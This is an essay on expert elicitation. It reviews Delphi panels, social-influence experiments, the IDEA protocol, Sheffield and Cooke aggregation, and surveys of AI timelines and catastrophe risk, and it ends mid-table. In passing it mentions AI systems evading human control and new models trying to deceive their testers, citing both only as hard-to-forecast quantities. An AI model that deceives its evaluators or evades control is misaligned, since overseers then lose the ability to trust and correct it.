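Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. This wording combines reliability and consensus into one goal, and most of the later argument about Delphi is over whether they are the same.

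*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; the same Helmer) describes a version with four questionnaires. The researcher first asks each expert privately for an estimate, then tells the panel the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Everyone may revise their estimate, and the researcher invites anyone outside the range to defend their answer or change it. The researcher may pass their reasons on to the others in the next round. The median of the final answers becomes the panel's estimate.

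Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains the purpose of each feature. In a meeting, the people who talk the most have a lot of influence, but Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. Anonymous questionnaires reduce that influence. Controlled feedback keeps out discussion that serves people's own interests instead of the problem. Repeating the questions lets people use what they have learned from the feedback. The researcher calculates the final answer from everyone's opinions, so nobody has to change their opinion to reach agreement, and the panel can still differ widely at the end.

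### What the experiments compared

In 1968 Dalkey's team tested the Delphi method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated almanac facts they didn't know but could sensibly guess, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the panel's median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p < 0.01), but 36% of the changes made the median less accurate.

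Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed the experiments that had accumulated by then. The table counts studies.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Tied | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate estimates | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion group | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If Delphi were only as accurate as averaging, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time. For the 5 to 1 split, the figure is 22%, so the evidence that Delphi is more accurate than a meeting is much weaker. Rowe and Wright also found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so a researcher who wants to avoid the problems of an open meeting may do just as well with one of those.

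Studies usually count a win for Delphi when the final group estimate is closer to a known answer than a benchmark is. Counting wins doesn't show how large they were or what caused them. Dalkey's main comparison used the panel's own first round as the benchmark, so the improvement includes anything the students would have gained just by thinking again.

Rowe and Wright criticised the studies for relying on student panels and almanac questions. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Students have little specialist knowledge to share, so the experiments may understate what experts could gain from one another. But people have some relevant information about an almanac topic such as telephones in Africa, and a panel forecasting the distant future may have much less, so the experiments may also overstate what such a panel would gain. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi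 Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions.

Good experiments are scarce partly because they need so many people. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that comparing panels of five with panels of nine would take 840 participants, because each panel counts as a single observation. The two earlier studies of panel size had far fewer panels and found no consistent effect.

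### Who changes their mind

The standard explanation for Delphi's success is that less accurate panellists change their answers more than accurate ones do. Dalkey called people who kept their first answer "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". If the holdouts are closer to the truth and the swingers move towards the rest of the group, the group average improves.

Suppose six of ten panellists give an event a 2% chance and four give it 12%. The mean is 6% and the median is 2%. If only the four change their estimates, moving halfway to the median, they reach 7% and the mean falls to 4%. That makes the mean more accurate if the true chance is 1%, but less accurate if it is 10%. Delphi studies normally report the median, which stays at 2% because nobody crossed it, so convergence alone cannot improve the reported figure.

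In Dalkey's experiments, participants who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate, but those answers also tended to be near the median. A group's median is usually closer to the truth than most of its members' answers, so people near it would tend to be accurate even if they had no idea they were right. They may have kept their answers only because the feedback gave them no reason to change them.

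The number of questions on which the whole group beat the holdouts rose from 94 to 125. If the swingers had only moved towards the group average, the holdouts would have stayed ahead of the group wherever they started ahead. Dalkey also compared people who had started equally far from the median, and found that those further from the true answer changed their estimates more. He described this as two forces, a strong "pull of the median" and a weaker pull of the truth.

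People who are wrong might be readier to change their answers because they lack confidence, know less about the subject, or find the majority against them. Rowe, Wright and McColl examined these influences in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), and Bolger and colleagues later tested two of them in a simulated Delphi. The 252 participants in the simulation answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, gave a reason for each answer and stated their confidence. Each then saw 6 to 18 answers with reasons, two-thirds of which always contradicted the participant's own answer.

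Even so, participants never changed much more than one answer in ten. Less confident people were no more likely to change their answers, although an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts had found the opposite. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. Accuracy did not improve, because changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced.

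This probably isn't evidence against the standard explanation, because most first answers were right, which left more right answers to change than wrong ones. If 35 of every 100 answers were wrong at first, and five changes went in each direction, then 14% of the wrong answers changed but only 8% of the right ones. People who were wrong must have been more willing to change their answers, unless the changes were concentrated on the questions that split the participants evenly.

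The design also removed a major source of information by presenting every participant with an opposing majority, even those who were right. In a real panel, a majority against you is some evidence that you are wrong. On eight of the ten questions, most participants had started with the correct answer, so honest feedback would have favored it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether people can pick out good arguments than about whether Delphi works.

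### Are reasons better than numbers alone?

Sharing reasons as well as numbers could improve accuracy, because a reason might reveal a fact that other panelists had missed. Dalkey tested this in an experiment where students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range explained them, and the whole panel read a summary before the third round. A control panel saw only the numbers. Dalkey concluded "unequivocally" that the reasons had not improved accuracy, but that is too strong for a comparison of two panels in which none of the changes was statistically significant. The result is also weak evidence about experts, who have better reasons to offer than students guessing at almanac facts.

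In the experiment by Bolger and colleagues, some participants saw three different arguments for each side and others saw versions of a single argument. The variety made no detectable difference to accuracy. On one question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better. A persuasive argument can still support the wrong forecast, so researchers can't judge the quality of feedback by how many people it persuades.

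Numerical feedback can also cause problems. Dalkey suspected that the median was too obvious a target and proposed telling each person only their percentile, such as "your estimate is higher than 80% of the panel's". Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that if panellists are shown how confident the others are to help them decide whom to follow, they may treat confidence as a sign of status, although it is a poor guide to expertise.

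Asking panelists for more than one number may improve accuracy more than giving them extra feedback. In another of Dalkey's experiments, 30 students gave a low, middle and high estimate for each question. After they saw the panel's figures, the median improved on ten questions and got worse on only one. The experiment had no control group, but its balance of improved to worsened medians was better than in any other experiment in the series.

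### Agreement as evidence

In Dalkey's first round, questions with more widely spread answers had larger errors on average, roughly in proportion to the spread, which seems to justify trusting a panel that agrees. Feedback weakened that relationship. In the second round, the panel's error was larger for any given spread, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred".

Suppose that in the first round a panel's error is typically half its spread, so a spread of 10 goes with an error of 5. Suppose feedback then halves the spread to 5 but reduces the error only to 4. The panel has become more accurate, but a reader who applies the first-round rule will expect an error of 2.5.

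Many researchers now use Delphi to produce agreement. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting consensus as a form of evidence and reports that the method is considered a gold standard, particularly in medicine. If readers are going to infer accuracy from agreement, the first-round spread is the safer figure to use, but they can't see it in a report that gives only the final range.

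Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, made a more radical objection in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), where he called Delphi's result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". In his view, real consensus comes from people learning from each other and arguing the issues out. A Delphi panellist who sees the median has in effect been given the "correct" answer. Panellists who stay far from it may have to justify their answer in writing, and they know that holding out could mean another tedious round for everyone.

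Sackman compared Delphi with experiments that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People who judged the movement alone reported very different distances. When they heard each other's reports in groups of two or three, their answers converged within a few sessions, even though the light never moved.

The comparison with Sherif's experiment is good but inexact. His participants had nothing to discover, whereas the students in Dalkey's experiments had some information about the answers, and the distance of their estimates from the truth affected how far they moved. Suggestion by the median cannot explain that effect, although thinking again might explain part of it. Delphi also beat plain averages 12 times and lost twice, which counts against the view that it produces only agreement. For a question about the year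 2100, however, Sherif's experiment seems a closer match than Dalkey's. If experts have very little information about the answer, the truth will have little effect on how they revise their estimates, and there is no reason to expect the median's influence to weaken too.

Some evidence directly supports the charge that Delphi panellists merely conform. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a summary of Rowe and Wright's review, mentions a study that measured how far panellists agreed after the exercise had ended. Agreement had hardly increased, and the panellists seemed to have changed their answers only to fit in with the group. Bolger and Wright conclude from the social psychology literature that anonymity does not remove all pressure towards consensus.

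Sackman also doubted that panellists think hard enough to learn from one another. While serving on a Delphi panel about home communication services, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. At that speed, a panellist has little time to weigh other people's arguments, and moving towards the median is an easy way to finish.

Finally, Sackman argued that Delphi had beaten only badly run meetings. Dalkey had chosen discussion leaders at random. In a 1966 experiment by Campbell, Delphi panels made better forecasts than discussion groups for 13 of 16 economic indicators and worse ones for two, but the discussion groups had no leaders and had to keep to a fixed time for each indicator. When Farquhar (1970) had groups make a complex software estimate, the face-to-face group did substantially better than the Delphi group. This is a reason to distrust the comparisons with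 meetings, but it doesn't affect the comparisons with plain averages, which gave the clearer result.

Sackman argued that a questionnaire is reliable only under the conditions in which someone has tested it. He was answering an objection he expected from practitioners, that Delphi is a tool and, like a ruler, doesn't need to be validated again for each use. He wanted institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its worth, though he acknowledged that he had not proved most of its results wrong. Given the experiments since then, a complete ban looks excessive, but his demand for testing was reasonable.

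### Revising without having to agree

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates and second round but drops consensus as a goal. Experts research the questions and answer them privately, then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out contrary evidence. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the researcher averages the second estimates.

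*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on predictions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on a particular reef. Seventy-six people, in eight groups, completed the first round, and 58 completed the second. The researchers could later check the predictions for 13 of the 14 quantities.

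For each question, participants gave a lower limit, an upper limit, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. The researchers then stretched or shrank every range to represent 80% confidence. For example, a range of 4 to 16 with a best estimate of 10 and 60% confidence would become 2 to 18, because each side grows by a factor of 80/60. Participants saw the adjusted ranges and could change them in the second round.

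In the table, the error score depends on the ratio between the estimate and the truth, after rescaling. Zero is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible score for a question. The figures for the eight groups are medians.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the eight groups | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Error of all 58 people's average | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Eight groups' ranges that contained the truth (target 80%) | 69% | 77% |
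| All 58 people's average ranges that contained the truth | 69% | 69% |

Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 reduced their overall error. The groups' gains were small, partly because few members changed their answer to any given question. Simple averaging within groups helped more, cutting the typical individual's error of 0.042 before the discussion by about 0.011. The second round cut it by a further 0.004.

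The improvement in calibration is encouraging because the ranges did not widen on average. But with 13 questions, the rise from 69% to 77% means the typical group's ranges contained one more correct answer. Four groups improved by that much, one got worse by the same amount, and three did not change.

There was little sign of conformity. The typical participant changed only three best estimates out of 13, and some of the largest improvements came from correcting mistakes. One person had predicted a starfish density of 60 and, after seeing the group's answers, explained that it should have been 0.6 (the true figure was 0.14). Another had misjudged where the reef was. Corrections like these are a good reason for agreement to increase, because they mean people are answering the same question.

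Hemming and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from second thoughts alone. Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the protocol also performed well on geopolitical forecasts against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. Discussion makes people's errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging. According to *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, the loss of independence in the geopolitical forecasts was fairly small, and better group accuracy made up for it.

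*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has since used the protocol to estimate the parameters of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Such models tend to rely on small panels, and the reef results suggest that revision helps small panels most. When Hemming and colleagues averaged all 58 people's answers, the second round barely improved accuracy and left calibration unchanged, presumably because averaging that many answers had already cancelled most individual mistakes. A second round would probably improve a survey of several hundred AI experts even less, unless the first round revealed that many of them had misread the question.

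## Should experts be led to agree, or should their separate estimates be combined by formula?

The evidence favours a mixed approach like the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss the question but answer separately, and a formula combines their answers. Discussion can bring out facts and arguments that combining estimates by formula cannot. Also requiring experts to agree seems to add little, and it can hide how uncertain they are. It is less clear whether the formula should weight experts equally or give more weight to those who did well on test questions, because good test questions for AI catastrophe are hard to write.

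### What agreement does to the error

Suppose three experts estimate how many years AI will take to reach some ability. They answer 10, 20 and 60, and the correct answer turns out to be 20. Their mean is 30, so the squared error of the group mean is (30 − 20)² = 100. The experts' own squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average 567. The difference between 567 and 100 is the spread of the answers, meaning their average squared distance from the mean: (400 + 100 + 900) / 3 = 467. The same relation holds for any set of estimates:

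squared error of the group mean = average individual squared error − spread.

The identity follows from splitting each expert's error into their distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them across experts gives the spread plus the group's squared error, and the cross term vanishes because the distances from the mean sum to zero. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) credits the identity to a 1995 paper on neural networks and a 2007 book by Scott Page. The identity also holds for probabilities, with Brier scores as the squared errors.

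Now suppose all three experts move halfway towards the same number. The table gives squared errors.

| They move halfway towards | New answers | Average individual error | Spread | Error of the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No movement) | 10, 20, 60 | 567 | 467 | 100 |
| The group mean, 30 | 20, 25, 45 | 217 | 117 | 100 |
| The expert who said 10 | 10, 15, 35 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| The expert who said 20 | 15, 20, 40 | 142 | 117 | 25 |
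| The expert who said 60 | 35, 40, 60 | 742 | 117 | 625 |

When everyone moves towards the mean, experts agree more and the typical expert becomes more accurate, but the group's answer is no better. A panel that reports its median gets a worse answer, because the median moves from 20, the correct answer, to 25.

The last four rows have the same spread, but the group's error ranges from 0 to 625, so a reader who sees only how closely the experts agree at the end can't tell these cases apart. The group does best here by following the expert who said 10. That estimate was wrong by ten years, but moving toward it corrects a mean that was too high.

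### Sharing numbers without reasons

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether people converge in this way when they see only each other's numbers. They split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the last two. The students earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to fit in.

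When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their own answers shrank greatly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also shifted from the middle of their answers towards the edge, and the students became more confident. The truth shifts in the same way in the timeline example, where the correct answer is 20. The answers first run from 10 to 60. After each moves halfway to the mean, they run from 20 to 45, and after a second such move they run from 25 to 37.5, which excludes the correct answer.

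Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. This is a fair warning about the range and the confidence, but the group's answer did not get worse. Since the spread fell and the group's error did not rise, the identity also implies that the individual students improved. Becker (2018) makes this point in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* and reports that a reanalysis by Farrell found such an improvement.

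Distinguishing individual error from group error resolves an apparent contradiction between Lorenz and colleagues and *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014). In the 2014 study, American students discussed 16 questions online for 90 seconds each, in groups of 8 to 10. Individual answers improved significantly on 75% of the questions, whereas students who answered twice alone improved on none. Individual answers can improve just because people move towards a reasonable centre, as in the second row of the table, so this result need not contradict Lorenz and colleagues.

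The kind of average people see also matters. On the question about murders, the correct answer was 198. The arithmetic mean of the first answers was 838, because a few were enormous, and the geometric mean was 174. Lorenz and colleagues showed students the arithmetic mean but judged the group by the geometric mean, which was too low on all six questions. Seeing an average that was far too high therefore moved the group's geometric mean up towards the correct answer, and the researchers suggest this is why the group's error fell slightly.

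### Who influences whom

Becker's thesis describes a larger experiment, first published in 2017, that varied who could see whose answers. Its 1,360 participants answered each question three times. In 13 groups of 40, everyone had the same number of connections and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In another 13 groups of 40, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The remaining 320 participants answered alone.

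| Change from first to third answer | Equal connections | One central person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the answers | −43% | −42% |
| Error of the group mean | −10% | No reliable change |
| Error of the group mean, if the central person pulled it towards the truth | | −43% |
| Error of the group mean, if the central person pulled it away | | +19% |

Both kinds of group reached about the same level of agreement, but only the groups with equal connections reliably became more accurate. Their mean improved because people with larger initial errors made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41).

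As Dalkey had found with Delphi panels, people with larger errors changed their estimates more, even compared with others who had started equally far from the average (a correlation of 0.25). In groups where this tendency was stronger, the mean improved more.

People who estimate more accurately are apparently harder to sway, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this resistance to improve a group's estimate. This seems risky for estimates of AI catastrophe, because an expert who won't move from 0% or 99% may have excellent reasons or may have defended that number in public for years.

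A later experiment did not reproduce the reliable improvement. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) divided 4,000 people into 200 groups of 20 and gave each group one question. Half of the groups exchanged only numbers, and half chatted for three minutes. The group mean moved closer to the truth in 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers and 54% of those that chatted, and neither rate differs clearly from 50%.

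Whether discussion helped depended on where people had started. It made the mean more accurate in 69% of groups when most members began on the same side of the mean as the truth, compared with 40% when most began on the other side. Becker and colleagues explain this by the influence of talkative people, who were hardly more accurate than others (as Dalkey had also observed). A talkative person was therefore likely to pull the mean toward the truth only when most of the group was on that side.

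*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern when it reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few very high answers had raised the mean, and to hurt when the answers were more symmetrical. In the timeline example, two of the three experts are below the mean of 30, so a random leader has a two-in-three chance of improving it. But the average squared error over the three possible leaders is 217, more than double the original 100, because following the expert who said 60 increases the error so much. Almaatouq and colleagues count how often the group gets closer to the truth, and acknowledge that other measures can give different results.

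Estimates of AI risk have this lopsided shape. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median was 5%, but about one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more. The mean is therefore above the median, and a discussion led by a random member would probably lower the panel's estimate. That would be an improvement if the true risk is below the mean and a mistake if it is above, and the panel doesn't know which is the case.

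### What small groups can work out together

Discussion had a much larger benefit in an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people, reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). Audience members first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

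The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Averaging can't remove a shared bias, but the groups' agreed answers were less biased even before they were averaged. Answering a second time doesn't explain the gain, because on questions the groups didn't discuss, averages of people's second answers were less than 3% more accurate than averages of their first.

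Navajas and colleagues also tried seven formulas on the groups' first answers, including the median and a confidence-weighted average. The answers the groups negotiated were more accurate than those from any of the seven formulas.

However, averaging the private answers that people gave after the discussion was the most accurate method overall, although the result varied between questions. Taking each of those answers from a different group helped further, reducing the error by 26% on average. Discussion had made answers within a group more alike but had driven the groups further apart, so answers from different groups shared less error. Everyone had agreed on a group answer before revising privately, so the experiment doesn't show whether discussion without that step would have worked as well.

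One minute of talking may have had a much larger effect here than in the chat experiment because the groups were smaller and used the time to reason instead of comparing numbers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in online chatrooms with 500 people and studied the transcripts. Some groups combined their first guesses. Others worked out a new answer, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. The more a group worked in the second way, the smaller its error tended to be (a correlation of −0.20). In a follow-up experiment, groups told to break the problem into parts were more accurate than groups told to combine their guesses.

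This kind of reasoning only works if someone knows the parts. Most people know roughly how high a storey is, but a panel on AI catastrophe has no comparable figure for the chance that a powerful system will evade human control. An hour of discussion may therefore clarify the panel's argument without improving its estimate.

### How a panel can check itself for conformity

A panel can include some questions that will resolve within months and use them to test whether its discussions spread information or just make members conform. One check is Becker's comparison of people who start equally far from the average. Suppose the panel's mean on a question was 30, one member said 20, another said 40, and the answer turned out to be 20. If both only wanted to fit in, they should have moved toward the mean by similar amounts. If discussion had spread information, the member who said 40 should usually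 have moved further. It would take a pattern over dozens of questions to show which had happened, since one question proves nothing.

Another check is how often the experts' ranges contain the true answer before and after discussion. If 80% of the first-round ranges contained it and only 60% of the final ones do, the discussion has made the experts overconfident, even if the central estimate improved. The panel should then publish both sets of ranges.

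Some members should also answer twice without any feedback, to show how much of any improvement comes from second thoughts alone.

Researchers can check forecasts about 2100 only in ways that don't require knowing the outcome. One way is to divide the panel into groups that have no contact with each other. If the members of each group agree closely but the groups settle on different numbers, the agreement within groups is little evidence of how much anyone knows. The differences between groups would then be a better measure of the uncertainty than the narrow range within any one group. Agreement between groups would be more reassuring, but the groups could all have started with the same mistake.

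### The Sheffield framework and Cooke's classical model

Two well-known procedures use opposite approaches to turn several experts' judgments into one distribution. In the Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, the experts negotiate. Each expert first gives private estimates, such as a median and a plausible range. A facilitator then shows everyone the resulting curves and leads a discussion. Finally, the group agrees on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after seeing the estimates and hearing the discussion.

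The imaginary observer lets experts agree without giving up their own opinions. Agreement need not produce a narrow range, because an observer who had heard good arguments for both 10 and 60 years should end up with a wide distribution. Experts who negotiate can also use information that no formula has. For example, they can ignore an estimate once the expert who gave it admits to misreading the question. The main danger is that a persuasive speaker gets too much influence, as the talkative members did in the chat experiment. Those chats had no facilitator, so they are only a rough guide to what happens in a well-run workshop.

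Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts instead of having them negotiate. They answer questions from their own field whose answers the researcher knows or will soon know. For each question, they give three figures that the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, an expert whose figures are right should see 5% of the answers fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The accuracy score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, deviate from these percentages at least as much as the expert being tested did. The table shows three hypothetical experts who answer ten questions.

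| | Below the lowest figure | Lower middle | Upper middle | Above the highest figure | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Expert C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

(The size of the mismatch is 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in each interval and p is the expected share. The score comes from comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

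A second score, informativeness, is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges, and each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. To double their informativeness score, an expert would have to give ranges about half as wide. If A and C were the only experts and C were twice as informative as A, C would still get only 0.4% of the weight.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. In the table, for example, B has one more surprise than A at each end, which could easily be bad luck, but gets an eighth of A's accuracy score.

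### Do the tested experts deserve more weight?

The largest body of evidence comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). They analysed 49 professional studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions on subjects such as food poisoning, volcanoes and ice sheets. About three-quarters of the experts gave probabilities that were too far from the actual results for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

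To test the weights fairly, Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of each study's questions to set them and scored the combined distribution on the rest. In a study with ten questions, they set the weights with eight, scored the result on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible splits. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that uneven would occur by chance about once in five million tries.

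The advantage of performance weights came entirely from their narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, they scored 0.43 on average and equal weights scored 0.54. Both are respectable, since a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. But two or three questions can hardly show that a range is too narrow, so the combined score may overrate performance weights for their narrow ranges. This is a serious weakness when estimating the risk of a catastrophe, where the unlikely outcomes matter most.

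The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, researchers calculated the weights from different groups of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one group, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the group. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

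Critics have also worried that an expert's score reflects luck or fatigue on the day, and so is a poor guide to their other answers. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers between experts to create 1,000 artificial panels for each study. If differences between experts were only noise, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average accuracy score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

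This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at stating their uncertainty on a given set of questions. It doesn't show that the same experts are better on a different kind of question. (Coherence weighting has a similar problem, since coherence on one topic is only weak evidence of accuracy on another.)

Much of the benefit may come simply from averaging the experts' distributions instead of their best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 predictions, averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as averaging the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. Performance weights therefore improved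 on equal weights by a factor of only about 1.13. Even this may overstate their advantage, because this comparison was separate from the one that held back some questions for scoring.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is worse still for AI timelines. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AI will reach some ability between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure that this will happen between 2060 and 2080. Averaging the endpoints gives 2044 to 2056, a period that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives weight to both ranges, as a sensible impartial observer would.

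These 49 studies compare formulas with each other, so they can't show whether Cooke's model is better than negotiation in the Sheffield style. A researcher could test this with little extra work, because the Sheffield procedure begins with private estimates. They would calculate performance weights from those estimates, let the same experts negotiate, and then score the weighted and negotiated distributions on further questions with known answers.

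### Why test questions for AI catastrophe are hard to write

A good test question draws on the same knowledge as the question of interest and has an answer the experts can't already know. To find one, Cooke and colleagues recommend describing the impossible experiment that would settle the real question, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. It is hard to say what a similar measurement would be for AI catastrophe. Researchers can ask about next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported AI incidents, but those questions test whether someone follows the field closely. An expert can predict benchmark scores very well and still have no idea whether safety measures will hold.

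Questions about rare events would be closer to AI risk, but like the forecasts for 2030, they barely distinguish between the experts unless a disaster happens. If an expert gives each of several independent disasters a 2% chance, there would need to be about 150 of them before the expert's estimates implied a less than 5% chance that none would happen.

AI companies have many unpublished measurements that would make good test questions, such as how often a new model tries to deceive its testers. But the companies' own staff may already know the answers, and giving their estimates more weight for answering correctly would reward access instead of judgement.

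The choice of test questions can also skew the result. Experts who expected fast AI progress score better on questions about its speed, and sceptics score better on questions about past warnings that came to nothing. If those groups also differ in their estimates of catastrophe, whoever writes the test largely determines the panel's final number. A researcher could reduce this risk by having people with opposing views choose the questions together before anyone answers them.

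The weights would be more defensible if a panel used them only for what the questions test. The panel could give more weight on capability timelines to experts who had predicted recent capabilities well, and weight all experts equally on the chance of a catastrophe once AI has those capabilities. Every expert would need to estimate the two parts separately.

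## How incoherent are current estimates of AI risk and AI timelines?

As a group, AI researchers give clearly incoherent timelines, because they expect machines to be able to do every task decades before they expect machines to be able to do every job. Incoherence is harder to show in the catastrophe estimates. Many that seem to conflict describe different events or come from different people, and surveys have rarely asked one expert for all the numbers that could reveal a contradiction.

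### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reports the 2024 round. The comparisons below use earlier rounds, mainly the one from October 2023, so they are good evidence of how AI researchers respond to different wordings but not of what they expect now.

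The table gives the dates by which each milestone had a 50% chance.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2116 | 55 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2016 date for occupations is the median answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which was 100 years. The other dates come from curves fitted to individual answers and then averaged.)

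A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, so they should have given at least a 50% chance that machines could do every job by then. But their forecast for jobs reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116, which puts it between 10% and 50% in 2047.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to economic deployment, which takes time after the technology exists. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines both milestones by what people could build machines to do better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. Deployment can therefore explain the gap only if many respondents ignored those definitions.

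AI Impacts has long known about the problem. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) calls the two milestones "conceptually similar" and notes that the one about occupations drew "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions some differences between the questions that might contribute to the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain most of a 69-year gap only if researchers considered such a disruption very likely. The question about all occupations also followed questions about particular jobs, which may have made people think of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

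The gap is also too large for differences between respondents to explain. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most questions went to a random 5–50% of respondents, so the groups should have held similar beliefs on average. At least one of the dates therefore depends heavily on the question's wording. The gap doesn't show that any one person gave contradictory answers, and someone who saw both questions together might have given closer dates.

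*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The forecast for tasks alone had already passed 50% by 2048, so an equal mixture of the two would give at least 25%. The lower figure of 20% must therefore partly reflect other choices about how to fit and combine people's answers.

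### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can ask how likely a milestone is by a given year, or in which year its probability will reach a given level. A coherent person's answers to both questions lie on the same probability curve. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the group asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task gave a median answer of 40 years from then, while the group asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

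Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) compared the same two framings in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
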